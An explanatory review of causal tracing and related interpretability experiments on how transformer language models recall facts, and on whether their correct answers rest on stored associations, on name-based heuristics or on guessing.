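# Causal tracing of factual recall, and whether a language model's correct answers rest on stored facts

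## What does it mean for an answer to rest on a stored fact?

Causal tracing is an experiment for finding the internal states that a language model depends on when it completes a factual sentence, such as when it continues "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to learn where a model stores facts, and their results pointed to the middle layers of the network. They traced only correct answers and assumed that the model had recalled them. That assumption needs checking, because a model could also answer "Sweden" by guessing from Lindgren's name.

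A model could correctly answer that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden in at least three ways. It may have learned her birthplace, which many texts mention. It may have stored nothing about her birthplace and respond to her name, because people with names like Astrid and Lindgren appear mostly in Swedish contexts in its training text. Or it may have little to go on except the form of the sentence, which calls for a place, and produce a country that is fairly likely after those words. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024), the source of this example, separates exact recall from heuristic answers and guesses. A heuristic answer is a confident one based on a surface cue, such as the apparent nationality of a name. A guess is an answer of the right type that changes when someone rewords the question.

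A test that counts right answers gives the same mark to a model that has stored Astrid Lindgren's country of origin, one that infers Sweden from her name, and one that guesses, but their answers differ on other prompts. A model that goes by the name will tend to place an American called Lindgren in Sweden too. A model that guesses may switch to Norway when the prompt reads "Astrid Lindgren is originally from". A model's score on a hundred authors is therefore not enough to show how far to trust it on another author.

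Training text can likewise push a model towards a correct answer in different ways. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text, then estimated which passages most influenced particular factual answers. For facts whose subject and object occur together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, close to 40% of the ten most influential passages for each answer supported the fact. About as many matched only part of it, such as one of the names. In one case the model correctly completed a sentence about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The method works from the model as it stood at the end of training, so it can miss the influence of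 passages that taught the model a common fact early on. A top passage about somebody else is therefore a reason to suspect that the model reached the answer another way, but it doesn't prove that the model never learned the fact.

Researchers usually write a simple fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Astrid Lindgren, born in, Sweden). A stored fact is an association between the three parts of one such triple that the model learned in training and encodes in its weights. The model also learns to connect Swedish-sounding names with Sweden, and its weights encode that tendency too, but the tendency concerns a class of names and would exist even if Lindgren had never lived.

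### Inside a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard design behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5. Much of the early work on factual recall used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, which is tiny by present standards.

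A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A surname like "Lindgren" may take up two or three of them, and the same goes for answers: for one prompt whose answer was Bedford, Saynova and colleagues recorded the prediction of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, as "Bed". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP layer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron), and each part computes a new vector and adds it to what is already there. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the state at position *i* after layer *l* is

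$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *a* is the output of the attention heads and *m* the output of the MLP layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) draws out a consequence that matters for every experiment of this kind: the running sum is the only channel through which components in different layers and at different positions affect one another. An experimenter who overwrites the sum at one position and layer therefore controls what the rest of the computation receives from that spot.

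Attention heads move information between positions. At the word "in", at the end of the Lindgren prompt, a head computes one vector (the query) and compares it with another vector (the key) at that position and each earlier one. The comparison gives each position a share, and the shares add up to one. The head then takes a third vector (the value) from each position, mixes these in proportion to the shares, and adds the result to the sum at "in". Heads cannot use later positions, so the state at "Astrid" carries nothing about "Lindgren". The last token of the name, called the last subject token, is the first position where the model has read the whole name. Whatever the model computes about Lindgren there cannot depend on the relation, "was born in", because those words come later.

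An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix to produce a larger set of numbers, applies a function that suppresses the weak ones, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Beckmann and Queloz use an idealised case to explain how this could store a fact. Suppose one of the intermediate numbers is high exactly when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and a single large weight connects it to an output that means "in San Francisco". The layer will then add the bridge's location to the running sum whenever the text is about the bridge. Real models usually spread each such feature over many neurons, but the same principle applies to directions in the vector space. A unit for Lindgren could add "Sweden" in this way, but so could a unit that responds to Swedish-looking names in general. Finding that an MLP layer contributes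 to an answer therefore does not show which of the two it holds.

After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Sweden" is the answer if it is more probable than any other token. Most experiments on factual recall measure how much its probability changes, because this is more sensitive than checking whether the top answer changed. All the components add to one sum, so several of them can raise the probability of "Sweden" at once. A single correct completion may therefore depend partly on a stored fact and partly on the name.

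A model's weights are the entries in its matrices, which training sets and which then stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the vectors it computes afresh each time it reads a text. A stored fact, if there is one, is in the weights, whereas the processing of a particular prompt shows up only in the activations. If the prompt had begun with an encyclopedia entry on Lindgren's childhood, the activations could carry "Sweden" even in a model whose weights held nothing about her. Meng and colleagues therefore used both causal tracing, which replaces activations, and their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes weights to insert a new association. A result about activations doesn't by itself show what the weights store, and several of the disputes over causal tracing are about how to infer one from the other.

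### The CounterFact dataset

Many of the experiments take their prompts from CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test edits. It has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects. Each record takes a true fact and provides a prompt that leaves out the object, two paraphrases of that prompt, ten prompts about similar subjects with the same correct object, and a false object to replace the true one. For the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris, the similar subjects might include the Louvre. One record changes the location of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. After a successful edit, the model should give the new answer to the paraphrases and still give the old one to the prompts about similar subjects.

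Causal tracing needs a dataset of facts that the model already stores. Meng and colleagues built one by keeping only the prompts that the model completed correctly. This filter checks whether the answer is correct, not how the model produced it, and Saynova and colleagues later found that a model could have used surface cues to answer a large share of the prompts that passed.

### Presence, dependence and knowledge

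Asking whether the answer "Sweden" rests on a stored fact can conflate three questions: whether the information is in the model, whether this answer depends on it, and whether that dependence is enough for the model to count as knowing where Lindgren was born.

The usual way to look for information in a model is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations. If a probe can recover "Sweden" from the state at the end of "Lindgren", the information is there in some form. But Meng and colleagues point out that the probe may pick up something that the rest of the model never uses. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, makes the same point about brains. If one area holds information in a readable format but that information never reaches other parts of the system, it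 plays no role in producing or explaining behaviour. In the Lindgren case, a probe might also recover "Sweden" from the look of the name rather than from a stored fact.

Testing whether an answer depends on a stored fact requires an intervention, because dependence is causal. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding (2023), that such a test should show that the system uses the information in its activations to perform the task. Beckmann and Queloz ask for something similar, and their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers at Anthropic held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can drive the output, but weaker evidence that an ordinary answer about the bridge depends on the feature at ordinary strength, since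 almost any component might have some effect if amplified enough.

In causal tracing, the experimenter obscures the subject with noise, which makes the right answer less likely. The experimenter then restores individual states from the undisturbed run to see which ones make that answer likely again. A large recovery shows that the answer can depend on the restored state, but it doesn't show what the state contains. Noise over "Astrid Lindgren" removes both whatever the model has stored about the author and the Swedish look of the name, and restoring a clean state from the end of the name may bring back either. To tell which, researchers need comparison cases, such as invented people about whom the model cannot have stored anything.

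Interventions can also miss a real dependence. Suppose the stored fact about Lindgren and the name itself would each be enough to produce "Sweden". If an experimenter erased the fact, the answer would stay the same, and the fact would seem to have contributed nothing. Measuring the probability of "Sweden" instead of the top answer helps somewhat, but less when the name alone already makes "Sweden" almost certain.

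Experiments can establish how a model produced an answer, but deciding whether dependence on a stored fact is enough for knowledge also takes an argument about what knowledge requires. There is some agreement that "bona fide knowledge" excludes guesswork, a view for which Saynova and colleagues cite a survey of scholars by Fierro and colleagues (2024). Beyond that, theories of knowledge differ. Suppose a model is asked where Lindgren was born, and it recalls "Sweden" from a stored association for one wording of the question but produces "Denmark" for another. Its first answer is correct and depends on the stored fact. Someone who thinks that knowledge must hold up across rewordings will deny that the model knows where Lindgren was born, while someone who requires only that the right association produced the answer may say that it does.

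## How does causal tracing work, and what did it find?

A causal trace compares three runs of a model on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the experimenter saves its internal state at every token position and layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise only to the vectors for "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The rest of the prompt still indicates that a city should come next, but most of the information about which building it is has been lost, so "Seattle" becomes unlikely. The restored run starts with the same noise, but the experimenter replaces the state at one position and layer with the one saved from the clean run, then lets the later layers compute as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, restoring that one state was enough to recover the answer.

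Meng and colleagues define two quantities from these runs. The total effect (TE) is the amount of probability that the correct object *o* loses when noise covers the subject:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

Here the first term is the probability in the clean run, and the asterisk marks the corrupted run. The indirect effect (IE) of a state is the amount of probability that comes back when the experimenter restores that state alone:

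$$\text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In a causal trace, the cause is the subject's name, the effect is the probability of the answer, and the intermediate variable is one of the model's internal states.

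In the Space Needle example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.60 (a figure invented for illustration), that state's indirect effect would be 0.60 − 0.001 = 0.599. Hase and colleagues also divide the indirect effect by the total effect to compare facts that the model holds with different confidence. Here the result is 0.599 / 0.922, so restoring the state recovers about 65% of the probability lost to the noise.

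The experimenter repeats the restored run for each position and layer. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model needs 480 restored runs, and Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten different samples of noise. The indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Each layer's state includes what earlier layers contributed, so restoring an early state and a later one may recover the same information. Restoring the last layer's state at the last token always recovers the answer completely, because the model computes its prediction from that state.

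### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. On average, the model gave the correct object a probability of 27.0%, and the noise cut this to 8.47%, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. For most of the statements, the probability without noise was much lower than the one Hase and colleagues report for the Space Needle.

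The states with large indirect effects fell into two groups. One group was in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, which is no surprise, since the model is about to answer there. The other was in the middle layers at the last subject token. Its strongest point was layer 15, where restoring a single state raised the probability of the answer by 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. (An appendix to the paper gives the average probability after this restoration as 15.0%, which would be a rise of only about 6.5 points. The two figures do not match, but either is large next to the total effect.)

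The early site was the new discovery. When the model processes the last token of "Space Needle", it has not yet reached the relation, so a large indirect effect there means it has already computed information about the subject that will help produce the answer.

To find out which components were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of the MLP layers or the attention layers instead of the whole state. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring its outputs around layer 32 raised the average probability from 8.47% to 16.5%.

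### Freezing the MLP layers

These results don't show where the information needed for the answer enters. Suppose an experimenter restores the clean state at the last token of "Space Needle" after layer 5, and the probability of "Seattle" recovers. The restored state may already have encoded the city. Or it may only have identified the building, and the later MLP layers, now receiving a better input, may have added the city as they normally would.

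Meng and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by freezing the MLP layers. They first recorded the MLP layers' outputs at that position in the corrupted run. They then restored the clean state as before, but forced the MLP layers to repeat their corrupted outputs, so those layers could not respond to the restored state. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention layers instead produced no such difference between low and high layers.

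This is better evidence for a lookup in the MLP layers than the indirect effects alone. It suggests that the low layers identify the subject and the middle MLP layers convert that into information relevant to the answer, after which the state no longer depends on the MLP layers at that position. However, the frozen layers kept adding outputs they had computed for a garbled name, so freezing them may have interfered with the clean state as well as removing their usual contribution.

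These experiments led Meng and colleagues to propose the localized factual association hypothesis, which is that a model's factual associations are located in the MLP layers within a specific middle range and are recalled when the model processes the last subject token. They proposed that each of these MLP layers takes an input encoding the subject and outputs memorized properties of it, that these outputs add up across the middle layers, and that attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. They then tested the hypothesis with ROME.

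The last subject token is not decisive in all of the paper's examples. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token for naming the manufacturer was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". These exceptions are easy to explain, because the end of each name adds little to its beginning. Two other cases fit the idea of recall less well. The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on the title "Madame", which applies to a great many French women. In another prompt, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to use the word "performing" to guess that the person played the piano. A trace can therefore reveal that an answer rests on a surface cue if the cue is at a different token from the rest of the name, but not if the cue and the stored fact would both show up at the last subject token.

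### What does a successful restoration show?

If restoring a state brings back "Seattle", that state is sufficient to recover the answer given everything else in the damaged run, including the intact words "is in the city of", which still contribute. The result doesn't show that the state is necessary in the undamaged model, which might have several routes that could each produce "Seattle" alone. Testing whether one route is necessary requires starting from the clean run and disabling that route.

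It is harder to infer from these states which weights store the fact. Restoring the clean input vectors for all the tokens of "The Space Needle" would fully recover the answer, because it recreates the clean run. But those vectors only identify the words, so the recovery wouldn't show that they store the building's location. Restoring a state in the middle layers may also help because that state identifies the subject clearly, while other weights supply the fact. Even if restoring an MLP layer's output recovers the answer, this doesn't prove that the layer's own weights hold the association, because the layer may be passing on or amplifying information from earlier layers.

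Hase and colleagues describe tracing as an estimate of how much information about the fact each state carries, judged by the state's effect on the correct answer. This is a weaker claim than saying that tracing shows where the fact is stored. The freezing experiment gives some evidence about storage, since it shows that the effect of low-layer states depends on later MLP computation, but it does not identify which layer's weights store the fact.

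### Averages and windows

The peak at layer 15 is an average over 1,000 statements, and individual facts can behave quite differently. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each prompt, restoring it raised the average probability of the answer to 19.5%. Choosing separately for each prompt made a larger difference with MLP outputs. Restoring them at the single best place for all prompts gave an average of 15.0%, while restoring them at the best place for each prompt gave 23.6%, close to the clean average of 27.0%. Some of that gain comes from picking the highest of many noisy measurements. Still, MLP outputs seem able to restore much more of a typical answer's probability than the 15.0% average shows, at places that vary from fact to fact.

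Hase and colleagues plotted which layer had the strongest effect for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For many facts, that layer was outside layers 4 to 9, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. An average peak therefore shows where effects tend to be large, but is a poor guide to the location of any single fact.

The MLP figures also depend on restoring several layers at once. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten adjacent layers together. Their result for layer 17, for example, comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network. They took the weak single-layer effects as a sign that information accumulates over many layers. That fits their hypothesis, but a window this wide can't show which of the ten layers matter.

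Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how restoring a window of neighbouring layers together affects the results. They restored MLP layers in GPT-2 XL one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effects of restoring the same layers jointly. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured effects by probability, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced a fairly weak peak around layer 15.

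Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers gives different results from restoring single layers. The layers may complete a computation together that none of them can complete alone, in which case the window's effect reflects a real joint computation. Restoring a block of layers may also keep corrupted information from passing through it, which would raise the answer's probability without showing much about where the fact is stored. They advise starting with single layers and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

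### Noise or another name?

Noise has to be strong for tracing to work. Meng and colleagues set its standard deviation to three times that of the model's token vectors. When they used noise of only one standard deviation, the probability of the correct answer fell so little that there was hardly any effect to trace. Tracing still found the same two sites after several other changes, including noise from a different distribution and noise on the token after the subject as well, but all of these variants still gave the model a meaningless subject.

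Another way to corrupt the prompt is to replace the subject with a similar one. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts for this. The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. To trace "The Eiffel Tower is in", for instance, an experimenter could run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and restore states from the Eiffel Tower run. In GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject with noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 for MLP outputs at the last subject token. The peak was much less visible with replacement, and it was two to five times higher with noise across the window sizes Zhang and Nanda tried.

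Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states unlike any that arose in training. They found some evidence in a different task, where GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". On ordinary prompts, certain attention heads at the end of the sentence put 58% of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads shifted to the other name, as they normally would. When they added noise there instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the components that normally guide these heads brought their behaviour nearly back to normal after the replacement, but not after noise.

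This evidence is tentative and comes from a task that does not involve factual recall. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks the pattern reversed, with replacement giving peaks up to four times sharper than noise.

The two corruptions also test for different information. Noise removes even the information that the subject is a famous European building, so a restored state could help "Paris" just by supplying that. The Colosseum is also a famous European building, so when it replaces the subject, a restored state has to supply something that favours Paris over Rome. Part of the peak under noise may therefore reflect general information about the subject, although the experiments do not show how much. The choice of replacement matters a lot when testing whether the model could infer the answer from the name alone. An experimenter could replace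 Astrid Lindgren with Tove Jansson, an author with a Swedish name who was born in Finland. If restored states then favoured "Sweden" over "Finland", it would be harder to attribute the result to a Swedish-looking name.

Replacing the subject with another is not always practical, because the two need the same number of tokens. An experimenter must also choose which part of the prompt to corrupt. For facts that change over time, *PRISM Edit* (2026) corrupts the subject and the date separately to distinguish their effects, using 500 facts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly.

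Meng and colleagues measured each state's effect using the probability of the correct object. Zhang and Nanda instead recommend the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a particular wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". These scores, called logits, are the values the model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. The two measures can rank states differently, because a rise in probability from 0.1% to 1% is a small change in probability but a large change in score.

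This choice bears directly on the last part of the localization hypothesis. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLP outputs over all layers, for the last subject token and for the tokens in the middle of the name. They then divided the first sum by the second:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
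| Noise on the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above one means the last subject token had the larger effect. With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the tokens in the middle of the name together had a larger effect than the last one. The middle MLP layers may still do what Meng and colleagues proposed, but the special importance of the last subject token depends partly on how the experimenter measures it.

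### Newer models and other architectures

Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-type models with 334 million to 20 billion parameters. In GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers also had a visible effect at the last subject token. The researchers suggested that attention might play a larger role in storing facts in these models, or that the models might have to gather the pieces of the subject's name in just one or two layers because they have fewer layers overall.

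Causal tracing gives different results in different model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 CounterFact prompts that each model had completed correctly. Most GPT models and the Llama 3 models showed the effect in early MLP layers that earlier work had found. In the Qwen 2.5 models, early attention layers had large effects as well. The DeepSeek-R1 versions built on Qwen or Llama each showed the same pattern as the family they were built on.

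Choe and colleagues then tested these components by removing them. Starting from a restored run, they put the corrupted output back into the layers where the effect was most concentrated and measured how far the indirect effect fell:

| Model | Fall after severing MLP layers | Fall after severing attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | about 70% | about 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 89% | about 11% |
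| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | about 84% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 84% | none |

Severing attention made little difference in the two Qwen-based models, even though restoring it had seemed important. Choe and colleagues argue that information can travel around a severed attention layer by other paths. In a third experiment, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. Removing early attention in this way did substantial damage in the Qwen-based models. They conclude that these models store a substantial portion of their factual associations in early attention layers.

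The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The third experiment counted how many of 50 tokens the model produced were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, not whether the model gave the right answer. Removing early attention at the last subject token could lower that count just by preventing the model from joining "Space" to "Needle", which is consistent with Meng and colleagues' second explanation. The severing results also indicate a large role for the MLP layers in every model in the table.

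Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. Restoring the whole layer's output does not show which expert helped. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8.

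For each model, they took 256 CounterFact prompts, chose a layer and an expert using half of them, and tested that choice on the other half. They added noise to the subject, restored outputs at the last token of the prompt, and measured the logit difference between the true object and a false one. In Qwen3, restoring the whole expert block at layer 44 raised the difference by 0.901 on average, which multiplies the odds of the true object over the false one by about 2.5. Expert 69 accounted for 0.463 of this, or 51.4%. Restoring it raised the difference by an average of 0.400 more than restoring the other experts active in the same layer. Its contribution was specific to the prompt, since restoring the output it had produced for a different fact changed the difference by −0.032. But restoring this expert never made the true object the model's top answer.

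Mixtral gave a different result. Restoring layer 19 raised the difference by 0.457, but the expert that Lu and colleagues had selected contributed only 0.099, which was 0.175 less than the other active expert. Restoring both experts that the router had picked raised the difference by 0.303 more, on average, than restoring other pairs from the same layer. An effect that looks localized to a layer can therefore come mostly from one component or depend on several together.

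Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so their experiment covers the stage just before the answer and not the early site at the end of the subject's name. They state that it does not identify where the models store knowledge. They also held the router's choices fixed, so the experiment does not show what the model would do if the router could send the token to a different expert.

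Causal tracing can also compare how a model recalls the same fact from text and from speech. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, traced SpiritLM, a model built on Llama 2 that accepts text and audio. They started from the nearly 1,000 prompts that Meng and colleagues had collected for GPT-2 XL and converted them to audio with a text-to-speech program. For each kind of input, they kept the prompts that SpiritLM answered correctly or nearly so. Their averages cover 754 prompts. To corrupt the spoken runs, they located the stretch of audio that contained the subject and added noise to the model's representation of it.

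With written prompts, SpiritLM showed almost the same two sites as the text-only model it was built on. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, though some remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues show the effects as heat maps on a logarithmic scale and do not quantify the drop in the paper's text. They conclude that the mechanism carries over only partly from text to speech.

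The experiment could also have weakened the signal. A transcription program that checked the spoken prompts had a word error rate of 19%, and Modica and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the set-up or in the matching of audio to words may have played a part. A spoken name can also take up more tokens than a written one, in which case restoring a single position would bring back less of the name. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found a similar gap for images, with both sites present in ordinary language models but only the later one in LLaVA-type vision models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both sites in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, but the early peak was weaker.

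All of these traces come from models with public weights, most of them small by current standards. A search of preprints posted since December 2025 found no causal trace of a current frontier model, although a company may have published one on its own site or run one privately. Outside researchers can't easily trace a model offered only as an online service, because tracing requires reading and overwriting the model's internal states, which companies don't normally allow.

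## How does a model get from the subject's name to the answer?

Causal tracing found large effects at the last subject token and at the last token of the prompt, but it doesn't show how information gets from one to the other. To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", for instance, a model has to combine what it computed at "Music" with the relation. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, 2023) studied how this happens in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

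Geva and colleagues propose that recall takes three steps. First, early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the state at the last subject token, which they call enrichment. Second, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt. Third, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that matches the relation and write it there. For Beats Music, enrichment might add "streaming", "technology" and "Apple" to the state at "Music", and the words "owned by" would lead the heads to pick "Apple". Geva and colleagues give the early MLP layers a larger role than Meng and colleagues did, and they argue that attention heads also store some of the associations.

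### Attention knockout

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, so an experimenter can test whether a route matters by blocking it. In attention knockout, the experimenter runs the model on an ordinary prompt and sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. If the probability of the answer falls, the answer depended on information that passed directly between those positions. Unlike causal tracing, knockout tests whether the model depends on a particular connection when its input is uncorrupted.

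Cutting a connection in one layer may have little effect, because the same information can cross in a neighbouring layer. Geva and colleagues therefore cut connections in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60% (for example, from 0.50 to 0.20). Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. That effect peaked in earlier layers, so the relation seems to reach the final position before the attribute does.

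The 60% figure probably overstates how much the answer depends on the subject. GPT-type models rely heavily on attention to the first token of a prompt, whatever that token is, and in many of these prompts the subject comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the connection to the first token intact, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40%, and the separate peaks for subject and relation remained.

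In GPT-2 XL, they also blocked every subject token except one. The answer usually survived if the last subject token stayed connected, but typically lost between 50% and 100% of its probability if only an earlier one did. This supports the early site that Meng and colleagues found, without relying on noise added to the prompt.

Later work has found similar routes in other languages and architectures. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) compared English with non-English prompts and found that subject and relation information reached the final position in layers 10 to 20 for both. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted the method to Mamba models, which carry information along a text without standard attention heads. Cutting off the subject in the late-intermediate layers again lowered the probability of the answer. In Llama-3-8B, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*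 (2025) found a strong flow from the subject for both correct answers and one class of false ones, so a strong flow does not guarantee a true answer.

### Enriching the subject

To see what the state at the last subject token contains, Geva and colleagues converted it into token probabilities, as the model normally does only after its last layer. They then measured the share of the 50 most probable tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. They call this share the attributes rate. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL included "Jr", "Sr" and "era". By layer 35 they included "hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers". On average, the attributes rate at the last subject token rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, well above the rate at other positions.

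A single piece of a name can carry some of these associations before the first layer, when the model has not yet identified the person. Geva and colleagues applied the same test to the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent the pieces of a name when they enter the model. The attributes rate for the best-scoring piece of each name averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. When they averaged the vectors of all the pieces in a name, the rates were only 4.1% and 11.5%. The layers therefore add most of the associations.

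Most of the enrichment comes from the MLP layers. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last subject token, the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

However, a high attributes rate is weak evidence of stored facts. The measure counts words that occur in passages about the subject without checking how they relate to it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which suggests a general association with Southeast Asia. A name that merely looked Swedish could also bring up "Sweden" and "Stockholm". The conversion into tokens is itself approximate, especially in the early layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge.

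Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that enrichment requires in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For example, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's name through only some of the layers and filled the gaps with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it didn't need the skipped layers. They repeated this until they couldn't remove any of the remaining layers without losing the answer.

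For most facts, this set ended in the early-to-middle layers, which fits Geva and colleagues' account. But it contained several layers, often with gaps between them, so no single layer supplied the fact. Most facts also had at least one deeper, longer alternative set that was enough to produce the same answer. We can't tell from these sets exactly where the weights store a fact, because a required layer might only convert the subject's state into a form that a later layer can use.

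### Extracting the attribute

Geva and colleagues tested the extraction step by looking at what each attention layer adds to the final position. They counted an extraction when the token this output favoured most was the model's eventual answer. At least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. MLP layers at the final position extracted it less often, for 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J.

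Extraction depends on both the subject and the other words in the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the extraction rate fell from 68.2% to 30.2% when Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject, and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to the other words. Extraction also depends on enrichment, since the rate fell by up to 50% when they gave the attention layers an early version of the subject's state. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject before an attention layer moved it to the top, so the heads do more than pass on whatever is most prominent there.

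Evidence from newer models also suggests that attention heads bring the relation to the final position. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to identify which of five relations a sentence expressed, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Probes that used the output of individual heads just before the answer were right about 90% of the time. When the probes could use only what those heads had taken from the last subject token, accuracy fell to about 65%. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from other words, although a probe can't show that the model uses it.

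Geva and colleagues then looked for the associations in the heads' weights. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights link a token of the subject's name to the answer. One head links "iPod" to "Apple", which looks like a stored fact about a product. Another links "van", from the name of Philippus van Limborch, to "Dutch" and "Amsterdam". A third links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish", and "oglu" to "Turkish". The links in the last two heads would help even with people about whom the model had stored nothing. An extraction therefore shows that the model took the answer from the subject's name, which it could do even without a stored fact about that person.

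### Adding up weak contributions

In nearly a third of the GPT-2 XL prompts, no single attention layer ranked the answer first, yet the model answered correctly. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) explain how this can happen in *Summing Up The Facts*, where they argue that a model usually recalls a fact by adding several contributions, each of which may be too weak or too unspecific to single out the answer on its own.

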